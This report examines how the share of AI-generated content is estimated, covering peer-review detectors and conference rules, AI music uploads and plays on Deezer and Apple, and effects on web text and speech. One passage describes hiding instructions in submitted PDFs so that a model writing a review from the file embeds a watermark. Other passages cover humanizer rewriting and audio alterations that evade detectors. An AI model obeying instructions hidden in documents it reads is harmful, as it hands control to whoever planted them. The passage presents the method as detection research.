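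A more useful survey would take a random sample of recent papers and ask their authors, with a promise of anonymity, how they used AI in each section, if at all. Researchers could then compare the answers with marker words in the same papers, including papers that disclosed no AI use. This would test Saad and Ting's assumption that people who use AI without disclosing it write like those who disclose it. Papers whose authors reported no AI use would also provide something closer to the missing baseline.

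## Peer reviews and the problem of joint authorship

Journals and conferences usually ask several other researchers to review a paper before accepting it. These reviews are a good test of what "AI-generated" means when people and models write together, because a review's judgments matter more than its wording. The conference ICLR also publishes its reviews, including those from before ChatGPT, so researchers can compare recent reviews with human ones.

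### Estimates from 2024 to 2026

Liang, Izzo and colleagues made the first large estimates in 2024, using the mixture method that Liang and colleagues later applied to scientific papers. As Shen and Wang (2026) recount in *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews*, their study estimated that ChatGPT had substantially modified 10.6% of sentences in reviews for the ICLR 2024 conference and 16.9% in reviews for the EMNLP conference. The 2024 study found no significant evidence of ChatGPT use in reviews for the Nature group of journals.

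Shen and Wang tracked peer reviews at ICLR and Nature Communications. They trained a detector for each venue on its human reviews from 2021 and on reviews written by a DeepSeek model, then ran it unchanged on samples from later years.

| Year | ICLR reviews classified as AI-generated | Nature Communications reviews classified as AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2 of 1,937 (0.1%) | 0 of 348 |
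| 2023 | 0 of 1,887 | 1 of 287 (0.3%) |
| 2024 | 133 of 1,818 (7.3%) | 8 of 460 (1.7%) |
| 2025 | 392 of 1,961 (20.0%) | 50 of 406 (12.3%) |

The results for 2022 and 2023 are good evidence that the detectors seldom flag human reviews. Their sensitivity is much less certain, because all the AI text in their training data came from one model and one prompting strategy, while reviewers use many models and prompts. Shen and Wang expect their figures to understate AI assistance, since the detectors may miss a review that a person wrote and a model polished.

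The years in the table cover slightly different periods for ICLR and Nature Communications. ICLR reviewers write in the autumn before the conference, so the 2025 reviews date from late 2024. The share at Nature Communications also rose fastest around then, between the third and fourth quarters. The journal is therefore further behind ICLR than it appears from the last row, because its 12.3% covers reviews from 2025.

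Pangram Labs reported that about 21% of ICLR 2026 reviews were fully AI-generated and more than half showed signs of AI use. This is close to Shen and Wang's 20% for the previous year, but the two figures come from different detectors, so they are not evidence that the share has levelled off. Shen and Wang also cite a survey, reported in a Nature news article, in which more than half of 1,600 academics said they had used AI tools while reviewing. Like the surveys of authors, this survey counts people rather than texts.

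### What conferences allow

Many of the reviews behind these figures may have broken no rule. In 2025, ICML banned reviewers from using language models at all. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia describe two regimes in its 2026 policy. One keeps the ban. The other lets reviewers use a model that protects confidentiality to understand the paper and polish their reviews, but they may not delegate their judgment to it.

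Other conferences have different rules. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, lets its 2026 reviewers use only a model it has approved, and only on certain papers. ICLR 2026 requires people to declare any use of a model, and holds reviewers responsible for whatever the model contributes.

*Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) combines a randomized experiment at ICML 2026 with a survey. One respondent thought the key was "to separate judgment from expression" by forming every evaluation first and using the model only to refine the wording. Many respondents wanted conferences to hold reviewers accountable for review quality instead of policing AI use. Respondents were divided on whether ICML should try fully automated, clearly labelled reviews alongside human ones, with 29.9% opposed and 16.1% unsure.

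A conference with a rule like ICML's more permissive one needs to know how many reviewers delegated their judgment. It cannot learn this from a share of AI-generated reviews that also counts merely polished ones.

### How Sem-Detect works

Sem-Detect, the detector that Duarte and colleagues built, tries to separate polished reviews from fully AI-generated ones. It relies on a regularity in how models review papers. Different models tend to make similar points about the same paper, while people make more varied ones. The method has five steps:

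1. A language model splits the review into separate claims. Sem-Detect keeps the evaluations, suggestions and questions for the authors, and sets aside summaries of the paper and general remarks.
2. Three AI-generated reviews of the same paper, with the same score as the review being tested, serve as references.
3. A program converts each claim *c*<sub>i</sub> into a list of numbers φ(*c*<sub>i</sub>) that represents its meaning, and finds the most similar claim *c* in the reference reviews. The similarity of this best match is *s*<sub>i</sub> = max cos(φ(*c*<sub>i</sub>), φ(*c*)), where a value near 1 means that the two claims make almost the same point.
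4. The program calculates five measures from the claims, including the average of *s*<sub>i</sub> and the fraction of claims with a match above 0.8. It adds four measures of wording, such as perplexity.
5. A classifier uses these nine numbers to label the review as human, LLM-refined or fully AI-generated.

In one example, an AI-generated review warned that a method might not scale to many parameters, and reviews by two Gemini models raised the same concern. The average best match for the whole review was 0.83, compared with 0.64 for human reviews of that paper.

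To train and test the classifier, Duarte and colleagues collected 3,065 human reviews of 800 papers from ICLR and NeurIPS in 2021 and 2022. Four models wrote new reviews of the same papers and polished each human review, with instructions not to change its content. Polishing left the number of claims almost unchanged, at about 23 per review, while the AI-generated reviews averaged 32. The typical best-match score was about the same for human and polished reviews (0.64) and higher for AI-generated ones (0.73).

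On test reviews, Sem-Detect correctly labelled 91.2% of the AI-generated reviews and 91.6% of the polished ones. It mislabelled fewer than 3.5% of polished reviews as AI-generated. It was weakest on purely human reviews, labelling 35.4% of them as polished and 0.7% as AI-generated.

Duarte and colleagues also compared Sem-Detect with EditLens, which estimates how heavily a model edited a text, using only human and fully AI-generated reviews. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, Sem-Detect caught 76% of the AI reviews and EditLens caught 61%. The reported uncertainties are 11 and 16 percentage points, so Sem-Detect's advantage may be partly due to chance. At a rate of 1%, the two were almost equal, at 97% and 96%.

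Comparing claims does not work well without the measures of wording. The claims alone scored an F1 of 0.59, averaged across the three classes, compared with 0.76 for the wording alone and 0.84 for both together. This is to be expected if polishing preserves a reviewer's claims, because comparing claims then cannot separate polished reviews from untouched ones.

Sem-Detect also misses more AI-generated reviews when they come from models not included in its training. It caught 67% of reviews from three such models, down from 91%, and 65% when the prompts were also new. In both tests, at least 96% of the reviews it labelled as AI-generated really were. It tends to label uncertain cases as "refined".

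Reviewers may also take some points from a model and add their own. Duarte and colleagues simulated this by replacing a quarter, half or three-quarters of the claims in 90 human reviews with claims from AI reviews. Sem-Detect did not classify most of these mixed reviews as AI until three-quarters of the claims had been replaced. A reviewer who took half of their points from a chatbot would therefore probably avoid the AI label.

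### Two answers for the same reviews

Duarte and colleagues then compared Sem-Detect's labels for reviews of about 600 ICLR 2026 papers with the EditLens labels that Pangram Labs had published for the same reviews.

| Label | EditLens | Sem-Detect |
|---|---|---|
| Fully AI-generated | 24% | 5% |
| LLM-refined | 32% | 61% |
| Human | 44% | 34% |

EditLens and Sem-Detect roughly agree on how many reviews involve AI, at 56% and 66% respectively. They differ almost fivefold on how many are fully AI-generated, which matters far more to a conference that allows polishing with AI.

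If 24% of the reviews are fully AI-generated, as EditLens estimates, then Sem-Detect detected at most about a fifth of them, far below the 65% it detected in its hardest test. That could happen if reviewers used newer models or gave them very different instructions. If Sem-Detect's estimates for all three classes are correct instead, and EditLens labelled no human-written reviews as fully AI-generated, then EditLens must have given that label to nearly a third of the polished reviews. That is also possible, because a model may replace most of a review's wording when polishing it.

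Both detectors could be right under their own definitions. If a reviewer gives a model a list of criticisms and asks for a full review, EditLens would probably score the result as heavily AI-written because the model supplied the wording. Sem-Detect could reasonably place it in the refined class because the criticisms came from the reviewer.

Sem-Detect's shares also need correcting for its known errors. If it made the same errors on ICLR 2026 reviews as on the original test set, about 50% of the reviews would be human, 47% refined and 3% fully AI-generated. The correction would raise the human share from 34% to about 50%, which is closer to EditLens's 44%. But Sem-Detect made different errors on unfamiliar models, so the corrected shares may also be wrong.

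Duarte and colleagues consider it desirable that Sem-Detect avoids the AI label in uncertain cases, because a false accusation does more harm than a missed case. That is a good reason to prefer its label when a reviewer's reputation is at stake, but not a reason to think 5% is the better estimate, since avoiding the label in uncertain cases tends to make the estimated share too low.

When Sem-Detect labelled a review as human or fully AI-generated, EditLens agreed about 70% of the time. Neither this agreement nor the disagreement elsewhere shows which detector is right, because nobody has a record of how the reviewers wrote their reviews.

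A conference could collect some of the missing evidence itself. Duarte and colleagues describe a method by Rao and colleagues, who hide instructions in a submitted PDF that lead a model to put a detectable watermark in any review it writes from the file. The watermark could identify these reviews. It would not appear if a reviewer gave the model only their own draft, so the method separates the two cases on which the detectors give conflicting results. It would still miss reviewers who noticed and removed the instructions.

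### Texts with a recorded history

For ordinary essays, Dycke and colleagues' AITDNA dataset records which parts came from a person and which from a model. Each participant wrote one text alone, then three more with a model that could continue the text or revise a selected passage. The log labels every token as human, AI or mixed, for example when a model corrected a person's word, and stores the prompt behind each AI contribution. To exclude text from outside chatbots, the researchers discarded any essay with more than 60 characters pasted from elsewhere.

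Visokay and colleagues ran their two web detectors on 258 co-written texts from AITDNA. In the median text, the model had produced 77% of the tokens. The average across the whole collection is about half because it includes the 95 texts that participants wrote alone. Open Pangram flagged 94.2% of the co-written texts and Binoculars flagged 34.1%, although both thresholds were set for a 1% false-positive rate on human text.

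The detectors evidently differ in how much AI writing a text must contain before they flag it, so choosing a detector also means choosing a definition of AI-generated text. Binoculars flagged fewer than half of the texts in which a model had produced over three-quarters of the tokens. Open Pangram and the commercial Pangram 4 each flagged at least a quarter of the texts in which the model had produced less than a quarter. If everyone wrote like these participants, one detector would put the AI-generated share at about a third and another would put it at nearly all.

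The 77% figure does not measure how much models contribute to ordinary writing, because participants had to use the model and the standard instructions gave them ten minutes per text. Only 10 of the texts in AITDNA are peer reviews.

Dycke and colleagues used the stored prompts to test a rule much like ICML's, under which a model may be used only to polish language. They treated a sentence as a violation if a model wrote it in response to any other kind of request. Commercial detectors performed badly under this rule, with GPTZero flagging 54% of compliant sentences and Pangram flagging 60%.

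The same detectors did much better at identifying whether a model had produced at least half of a text. Pangram wrongly flagged 15.5% of the texts below that threshold, and GPTZero 11.5%. A rule about prompts is much harder to apply, because a detector can analyze only the final text.

### Four ways to count a contribution

The possible measures can diverge widely, as an invented example shows. Ana reads a paper, decides to recommend rejection, and notes three weaknesses. She gives her notes to a model, which writes a full review and suggests two further weaknesses. She keeps one, deletes the other and rewrites a few phrases. Ben uploads the paper to a chatbot and asks for a review and a score. He accepts its score and its four criticisms, but rewrites most sentences in his own words.

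Both final reviews have 400 words and four criticisms. The table shows how much of each is the model's work under four measures.

| What is counted | Ana's review | Ben's review |
|---|---|---|
| Words in the final text | 360 of 400 (90%) | 80 of 400 (20%) |
| Changes recorded in the editor | 1 of 10 (10%) | 1 of 40 (2.5%) |
| Criticisms | 1 of 4 (25%) | 4 of 4 (100%) |
| Decisions: the score, and which points to raise | 0 of 2 (0%) | 2 of 2 (100%) |

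Ana's review looks far more AI-generated than Ben's when measured by words, but Ben's looks more AI-generated when measured by criticisms and decisions. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia warn of the same reversal, in which a reviewer who followed the rules looks more suspicious under a detector than one who broke them. Ben also put a confidential manuscript into a chatbot, which many conferences would forbid even if he had then written every word of the review himself.

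Counting words gives the most detail about the text. *Detecting LLM-Generated Tokens in Human–LLM Coauthored Text* (2026) tries to identify the author of each token instead of labelling the whole document. But even perfectly accurate token labels for Ana's review would not show that she supplied three of the four criticisms.

Counting changes is a poor measure, because the model inserted the whole draft in one change, while most of Ana's changes replaced only a word or two. EditLens avoids this problem by estimating how much the text changed overall, but it would still give a high score to a thorough polish. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) uses separate classes for polishing a text's surface and for reorganising its argument. That distinction is closer to the one conference rules are about, although a reviewer may have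 a model reorganise a review without adopting any of the model's opinions.

Counting criticisms fits those rules even better. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026) labels each insight in a review as human, AI or joint. The joint label would suit a criticism that Ana noted in five words and the model developed into a paragraph with a new supporting reason.

The source of an idea is hard to infer from the finished review. Suppose that a paper leaves out an obvious comparison with earlier work. Ana's review, the output of Ben's chatbot and the three reference models' reviews would probably all mention the omission, so Ana's point would match the AI reviews even though she thought of it herself. Sem-Detect reduces this problem by averaging over many claims, but a short review with only a few obvious criticisms could still look machine-made. Duarte and colleagues acknowledge that the method may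 stop working if models produce insights as original as those of human experts.

Decisions matter most under ICML's rule. AI involvement in them is also the hardest to detect, because a score of 4 looks the same whether a person or a model chose it. Only a record of the reviewer's work, or an honest account from the reviewer, could show which of them did.

### Enforcing the rules

Saha, Juneja and colleagues conclude in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) that conferences have no reliable way to enforce a rule that allows LLMs only for polishing. They found that detectors can mistake polished human reviews for AI-generated ones, as *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* notes.

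A complete ban is easier to check, because any sign of AI writing is evidence of a violation. Saha and colleagues put one type of AI-written review through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to avoid detection, and Pangram still labelled about 93% of the results as AI or mixed. But they tried only a single automatic pass, and a determined reviewer could do more. They expect a ban to catch careless reviewers and lead others to disguise their use of AI better. A ban would also deny honest reviewers whatever time models save them.

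False accusations also remain a problem when violations are rare. In Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia's example, 1% of 20,000 submissions break the rule, and a detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1% flags 160 submissions correctly and 198 wrongly.

*Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (Las Vergnas, 2026) illustrates how little a detector's score may reveal about how a text was written. Las Vergnas developed the article in a long exchange with GPT-6.1, which contributed outlines, technical perspectives and wording. Las Vergnas then rewrote the final version to simplify and reorganise it. The share of the text that Pangram labelled as AI rose from 10% to 23% after this human rewriting, then fell to 17% after some typographical corrections. This is one author's account of one article.

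Records of how reviewers use AI would provide better evidence. Some ICML respondents proposed that conferences offer every reviewer an approved model and log its use. The log would show whether a reviewer asked the model for a grammar check or an opinion, but it would not cover other chatbots. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia warn against more intrusive monitoring, such as recording reviewers' keystrokes.

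### Effects on scores and acceptance

*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo and colleagues, 2025) used GPTZero to identify AI-assisted reviews for ICLR 2024 and found that they raised papers' scores and chances of acceptance. This suggests that the models did more than change the wording of reviews. Because models tend to give generous scores, Duarte and colleagues specified the score whenever they had a model write a review. Otherwise, Sem-Detect might have learned to recognise leniency instead of authorship.

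Errors in the detector's labels would normally make such an effect look smaller than it is. Suppose AI assistance raises a review's score by half a point, 90% of the flagged reviews are AI-assisted, and 10% of the unflagged ones are too. The measured difference would be 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.4 points. The errors could instead make the effect look larger if the detector were more likely to flag favourable reviews, for instance because polite praise resembles a chatbot's style.

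The finding also combines every kind of joint authorship. A reviewer who copies a chatbot's verdict may give a higher score as a result, while one who uses AI only to polish a finished review has already chosen the score. If most of the flagged reviews were only polished, the effect among fully AI-generated ones could be much larger than the average. Reviewers who use AI may also already be more lenient or less sure of themselves. Comparing reviews of the same paper removes differences in quality between papers, but not differences between reviewers.

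Higher scores do not necessarily mean worse reviews. Duarte and colleagues used a model to check the claims in reviews of 30 ICLR 2021 papers against the papers. Human reviews averaged 0.32 clearly false statements each, and AI reviews averaged between 0.03 and 0.17, depending on the model. The models may have made fewer mistakes because their comments were more superficial, with fewer specific statements that could be wrong.

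A conference could measure the effect on acceptance more directly by randomly choosing which reviewers may use a model and comparing the scores they give. This would not require a detector or a definition of an AI-generated review.

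## Music, images and video: what is uploaded and what is heard or seen

A song on a streaming service may have millions of listeners or none, so the AI-generated share of uploads can differ from the AI-generated share of plays. Both can be measured because streaming services log every upload and play. Deezer, a French streaming service, receives nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of its new music on peak days, according to its *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026). All the AI tracks in its catalogue account for only 1% to 3% of plays.

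### Uploads to Deezer since 2025

Deezer began running a detector on its music in January 2025, when AI tracks made up roughly 10% of daily uploads (The Next Web, *Over half the music uploaded to Deezer is now AI*, 2026). The share was 28% by September (Music Business Worldwide, *Nearly a third of all tracks uploaded to Deezer*), and it reached 34% in November and 39% in January 2026 (Music In Africa, *AI-generated music now makes up a third of daily uploads to Deezer* and *Deezer ramps up fight against AI music fraud*). It was 44% in April (Deezer, *AI-generated tracks now represent 44% of all new uploaded music*, 2026) and had passed 50% by June (Deezer, *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads*, 2026).

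| Date | Fully AI-generated tracks a day | Share of uploads | Other tracks a day (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 10,000 | 10% | 90,000 |
| April 2025 | 20,000 | 18% | 91,000 |
| September 2025 | 30,000 | 28% | 77,000 |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% | 97,000 |
| January 2026 | 60,000 | 39% | 94,000 |
| April 2026 | 75,000 | 44% | 95,000 |
| June 2026 | 90,000 | Over 50% on peak days | – |

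The last column is calculated from the two before it and is rough because Deezer rounds its daily counts. It shows no clear trend, while the number of AI tracks rose more than sevenfold by April 2026. People seem to upload about as much non-AI music as before, and the AI share has grown because AI tracks are uploaded in addition to it.

The Next Web describes June 2026 as the first month when AI produced more than half of the uploads. Deezer gives that figure only for peak days, so the monthly share may have been a little lower.

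Deezer's totals for AI tracks do not fit its daily counts very well. It detected over 13.4 million AI tracks in 2025 and over 42 million between January 2025 and August 2026, which leaves roughly 28.6 million for the first eight months of 2026. Even 90,000 a day would give only about 22 million in that time. The larger total may include older tracks that the detector found in the existing catalogue.

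### How the detector works

Deezer's detector looks for artifacts that music generators leave in the sound, usually too faint for people to hear. Dugelay, Barand and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Robustness in AI-Generated Music Detection*, explain where they come from. Most generators first produce a compressed version of a song, then expand it into a full sound wave through a series of network layers. Each layer adds small peaks of energy at regular intervals along the frequency scale. A layer that multiplies the number of samples by *k*, starting from a sampling frequency *f*<sub>s</sub>, leaves

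⌊*k*/2⌋ + 1

peaks, spaced *f*<sub>s</sub> apart. With *k* = 8 and *f*<sub>s</sub> = 2 kHz, for example, there are five peaks, at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 kHz. Their positions depend on the network's design and not on the music it learned from, so a generator leaves the same pattern in every song. One early detector simply averaged a track's spectrum over time, subtracted the smooth background and passed the remaining peaks to a basic classifier. It was more than 99% accurate on unaltered tracks.

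Deezer says its detection tool is 99.8% accurate. The tool may miss about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flag fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. At those rates, the Rogan-Gladen correction would barely change the estimated AI share of uploads. But Deezer researchers Afchar, Meseguer-Brocal and Hennequin (2025), who also reached 99.8% in a test in *AI-Generated Music Detection and its Challenges*, warned that such a score may not hold for altered audio or unfamiliar generators.

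Simple changes to the audio can defeat some detectors. Playing a song slightly faster moves every peak, so a detector that looks for peaks in fixed places no longer finds them. Dugelay and colleagues cite one detector whose accuracy fell to between 1% and 3% after a change of pitch. *The AI music arms race*, an academic test on 30,000 tracks, also found that a commercial detector failed on altered audio.

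Dugelay and colleagues, two of whom work at Deezer, have a partial solution. Playing a track α times as fast turns each frequency *f* into α*f*, and

log(α*f*) = log *f* + log α.

The whole pattern therefore shifts along a logarithmic scale without changing shape. Their detector looks for the pattern at every possible position and remained nearly perfect at speeds between 0.7 and 1.4 times the original. It is less robust to pitch changes that don't affect the speed.

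Missed tracks could distort the listening share much more than the upload share. Deezer keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations, but it may recommend those it misses. Suppose the detector misses a tenth of AI tracks, and each missed track gets ten times as many plays as a detected one. If the detected tracks have 2% of streams, the missed ones have another 2.2%, so the published share would be less than half the true share.

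### Other counts of new music

Apple Music built its own detection technology. Its vice president, Oliver Schusser, said in an interview published on 22 April 2026 that more than a third of the music delivered to the service was AI-generated, according to AppleInsider. TechRadar's *‘Every label in the world is delivering AI’* quotes him defining AI music here as "100% AI". His figure is compatible with Deezer's 44% for the same month.

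SubmitHub, a website where musicians send songs to playlists and blogs, found a lower share of fully AI-generated music than Deezer did. MusicRadar's *Nearly 40% of music released last month used AI* reports that SubmitHub's detector scanned over a million tracks released in July 2026 and classified 23.2% as fully AI-generated and another 15.3% as containing AI audio that people had modified. The gap may be partly because a collection of released songs could contain less spam than everything delivered to a streaming service. The detectors also differ, and nobody has published results from all of them on the same tracks. Deezer and SubmitHub both supply their detectors to other companies, so they stand to gain from public concern about AI music.

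SubmitHub's two classes add up to 38.5%, so the definition matters here as much as it does for text. The record industry has proposed separate labels for "AI-generated" and "AI-assisted" songs. The first would cover songs with AI lead vocals or key instrumental parts, according to Smithsonian Magazine. A song composed by a person but sung by an AI voice could therefore be labeled "AI-generated" without being fully AI-generated in Deezer's sense.

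### From uploads to listening

In September and November 2025, Deezer said that AI-generated music made up about 0.5% of streams and that up to 70% of those streams were fraudulent. In January 2026, it put the share at 1% to 3% and said that up to 85% of streams of AI-generated music in 2025 were fraudulent. Fraudsters typically use bots to play a track repeatedly so they can collect the royalties. An attention-weighted share should exclude these plays because nobody is listening.

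The apparent jump in listening to AI tracks could consist entirely of fraud. If 70% of AI streams were fraudulent in November, genuine plays of AI tracks made up 0.15% of all streams. The January figures give a share between 0.15% and 0.45%. Fraud made up 8% of streams across the whole catalogue in 2025, so AI tracks accounted for between about 0.2% and 0.5% of genuine streams. Deezer gives its fraud rates for AI tracks as upper limits, so the true share may be higher.

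Apple's figures are similarly low. Schusser put AI music "below 0.5% of usage" in April, and Apple told the industry in a May letter that it made up significantly less than 1% of plays, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple Music shares what it is doing to ‘keep music fair’*.

Deezer attributes the low share of streams to its policy of excluding detected AI tracks from algorithmic recommendations and editorial playlists. Because this policy makes listeners less likely to come across AI music, the low share does not show that they dislike it.

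The gap between uploads and plays also looks larger than it is, because the two shares have different denominators. Let *u* be the AI-generated share of a set of items, and let *k* be the attention that the average AI item gets as a fraction of what the average human item gets. The attention-weighted share is then

*uk* / (*uk* + 1 − *u*).

If half of all articles are AI-generated and each gets a tenth of the attention of a human-written one, AI-generated articles get 0.05/0.55, or about 9%, of all attention. The shares of items and attention also determine *k*, the attention an AI-generated item gets relative to a human-made one. At Apple, where AI-generated music makes up a third of uploads and 0.5% of plays, *k* is about one hundredth.

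But *u* describes new tracks, while the plays cover tracks of all ages. If only a tenth of listening goes to tracks from the past year, and nearly all AI tracks are that recent, AI music would have 5% of the listening to new tracks, and *k* would be about a tenth. The average AI track would then be about ten times as popular, relative to its human competitors, as in the first calculation. Neither company publishes separate figures for plays of new and old music.

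### How many people an AI track reaches

TechRadar's summary of the Apple interview misreported 0.5% of usage as 0.5% of users. The share of people who hear any AI music is probably much higher. Deezer (2026) found that nearly 57% of the more than 53,000 people who joined in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. These new users had come from other services, so Deezer's recommendation policy could not have kept the tracks away from them.

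Most people can have at least one AI-generated track saved even if such tracks are rare. If one saved track in 200 is AI-generated and these tracks are spread randomly, about 57% of people with 168 saved tracks will have at least one. The percentage of people with such a track does not show how often anyone plays them.

Most people seem not to notice AI-generated songs. In a 2026 Ipsos survey for Deezer across eight countries, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained no fully AI-generated music. In the previous year's survey, 97% of respondents failed a listening test with two AI songs and one human song. If passing meant labelling all three correctly, random guessing would give a 12.5% pass rate. The actual rate of 3% suggests that listeners tend to assume a song is human-made. Someone who answered "human" 80% of the time, regardless of the song, would pass about 3% of the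 time.

### Search results and chatbot answers

Researchers outside a search company usually cannot see how many people read each web page, so they use search rankings. In He and Govindan's study, 43.8% of how-to searches on Bing had at least one AI-dominated site in the top ten. Like Deezer's 57%, this figure measures reach. If every search returned ten results, AI-dominated sites held at least 4.4% of the places, or about 5.6% if they were spread at random across searches. Their share of clicks may be different, because most people choose from the first few results.

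Graphite's finding that AI-generated articles largely do not appear in Google or ChatGPT points the other way, but the agency has a commercial interest in search traffic. A UTS article discussing the study suggests that people may still like to read information written by other people. A low search ranking would be weak evidence for this, because a search engine may demote a page before readers can judge it. A lack of chatbot citations would be even weaker evidence, because readers can take the chatbot's answer without opening any of the cited pages.

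### Images and video

The music figures are not a reliable basis for estimating the AI share of images or video, because people make and share these differently from music. The peaks that a music generator leaves in a sound wave also can't help identify AI-generated photographs. Researchers can study a video platform directly in two ways, which answer different questions.

One way to measure what a platform shows people is to open a new account and record the videos that appear. The AI share of the first 500 videos, for example, measures what the platform recommends to someone with no viewing history. It does not measure the AI share of everything on the platform or of what established users watch. AI videos could make up 5% of a platform's uploads but 20% of what it shows to new accounts. Results from a single account also depend on its location and on how long each video is watched, so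 a study needs many accounts.

The other approach is to draw videos at random from everything uploaded, watched or not. This gives a true upload share, but the researcher needs either the company's cooperation or some way to sample videos that its search and recommendations do not show. With view counts for the same videos, the researcher could also calculate an attention-weighted share.

Detection is harder to define for video than for a fully AI-generated song, because a person may film a clip and add an AI voice, or put an AI thumbnail on an ordinary recording. Apple Music faces a similar problem because it will require labels and distributors to declare when AI created "a material portion" of a recording, composition, artwork or video (Alston, 2026, *Apple Music Introducing 'Made With AI' Labels for AI-Generated Tracks*). An album that people wrote and performed could carry an AI tag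 because of its cover, so researchers would have to count the categories separately.

### What unheard output can still do

An attention-weighted share misses some effects of AI output. Songs with no real listeners can still enter the training data of later models and reduce what human artists earn. Streaming services pay royalties from a limited pool, so every fraudulent payment leaves less for everyone else, according to an article published by WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property.

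So far the loss from detected AI tracks appears small. If a service divides €1 million in proportion to plays and AI tracks have 2% of them, those tracks would receive €20,000. If the service identifies 85% of those plays as fraudulent and refuses to pay for them, as Deezer does, the AI tracks would receive about €3,000. Bot plays that the service fails to catch would add to the loss.

Deezer cites a much larger forecast, that nearly 25% of creators' revenue, up to €4 billion, will be at risk by 2028. The forecast comes from a study that Deezer took part in, by CISAC, a body that represents authors' and composers' royalty societies. For streaming royalties alone to fall by a quarter, AI music would need a far greater share of paid plays than it has at Deezer or Apple today.

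AI uploads may also make other work harder to find. Roughly half of the new tracks on Deezer each day are now made by AI. But about 95,000 other tracks are also added each day, so an unknown musician would be hard to find even without them. Few people pick tracks at random, so the effect on listening depends on how they discover music. Deezer plans to let users exclude AI music from search results before the end of 2026.

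Platforms bear costs even for tracks that nobody plays. Deezer has stopped storing high-resolution copies of AI tracks, and in July 2026 it announced that it would delete AI tracks that were used for fraud or had not been played for at least six months. Such deletions lower the AI-generated share of the catalogue but not of uploads, so a researcher who measured only the catalogue could mistake the deletions for a decline in AI music.

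The AI-generated share of uploads is better for studying storage costs or training data, while the share of plays is better for studying what people hear. Neither measures lost income, which depends on how a service pays for plays and how much fraud it catches.

### The platform data that would settle it

Streaming services already hold most of the data researchers would need. For the tracks released each month, a service could publish how many were AI-generated and how many were not, along with each group's genuine plays and listening time. Researchers could then compare AI's share of uploads with its share of listening for the same set of tracks. The service could also report whether each play came from a recommendation, a search or the listener's own library, and let outside researchers test its AI detector on a random sample of tracks.

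Declarations from artists would help but could not replace detection, because some may be false. Ultimate Classic Rock (2026) reported that SubmitHub's results raised the question of whether nearly a third of creators had falsely denied using AI.

Even complete records would not show whether people avoid AI music or never encounter it. To find out, a service could recommend AI and human tracks on the same terms to a randomly chosen group of users, keep its usual rules for everyone else, and compare what the two groups play, skip and save. Deezer's planned filter will be less informative, because the people who switch it on will be those who already object to AI music. A video platform or search engine could run the same experiment with its own recommendations or rankings.

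## Effects on language, ideas and opinion

Counts of AI-generated items do not show whether AI has changed what people write, say or believe. Researchers have looked for such changes by comparing web pages from successive months, counting words in podcasts and papers, and running experiments in which people talk to a chatbot. The experiments give the best evidence of cause because researchers assign the chatbots at random. In most of the other studies, something else that changed after 2022 could explain the result.

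### The tone and variety of the web

Dolezal and colleagues, who put the AI-generated share of new websites at about 35%, also tested six common fears about AI text. For each of 33 monthly samples, they calculated an overall AI score and one measure for each fear, then checked whether each measure rose and fell with the AI score. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least that strong if the measure and the score were unrelated.

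| Fear | Monthly measure | Correlation with AI score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas become less varied | Average similarity in meaning between pairs of pages | 0.47 | 0.004 |
| Writing becomes artificially cheerful | Share of pages that a program rates as positive | 0.56 | 0.0003 |
| False claims become more common | Share of checked claims that evidence contradicts | −0.19 | 0.27 |
| Pages link to fewer sources | Outbound links per 1,000 words | −0.12 | 0.48 |
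| Text becomes longer and emptier | How far a program can compress the text | −0.02 | 0.89 |
| Individual styles disappear | Three-character sequences that pairs of pages share | 0.24 | 0.17 |

Only the first two correlations are statistically significant, and they do not show that AI caused the changes. AI text rose over almost the whole period, so anything else that rose steadily would correlate with it too.

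Comparing AI pages with other pages avoids that problem. Pairs of AI pages were 33% more similar in meaning than pairs of other pages, and positivity scores averaged 0.70 for AI pages and 0.34 for the rest. But the two groups may cover different subjects, which could explain some of these differences. For example, a company that sells a service has reasons both to sound cheerful and to use AI.

The difference in similarity is also smaller than it sounds, at 0.070 against 0.053 on a scale where 1 means identical. If 35% of pages involve AI, and an AI page and a human page are no more alike than two human pages, the average similarity across all pairs would rise by only about 4%.

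*AI-driven imitation can increase semantic diversity in news while omitting source information* (2025) comes closer to isolating AI's effect because the models imitated existing news articles. The imitations were more positive than the human articles and contained fewer names and numbers, but they could make a collection of news more varied in meaning. AI text may therefore make writing more positive in general, while its effect on variety depends on what people ask for.

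The result on false claims is weak evidence that accuracy held up. Fifty people each checked claims from five pages, with some overlap, so the test covered at most 250 pages, or seven or eight a month. A substantial rise in errors could easily go unnoticed in a sample this small. Claims that the checkers could neither confirm nor refute did not count as false.

The test of style has a different weakness, because shared three-character sequences depend on subject and spelling as well as on an author's voice. With 33 months of data, a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be significant, so the correlation of 0.24 is inconclusive. In the accompanying survey of US adults, 83% agreed that individual styles were disappearing, and this test is too crude to show they were wrong.

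### Model-favoured words in speech

When a word becomes more common in writing, people may have adopted it or a model may have inserted it, so unscripted speech is better evidence of adoption. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, scored words by how much more often ChatGPT used them than people did. A later version of the study tracked those words in 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier judged to be spontaneous conversation.

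They used a method called synthetic control to estimate how often each word would have been used without ChatGPT. For each word, they found a weighted mix of words that ChatGPT does not particularly favour, chosen so that the mix's frequency closely matched the word's before ChatGPT's release. The estimated effect is the gap between the two frequencies after the release.

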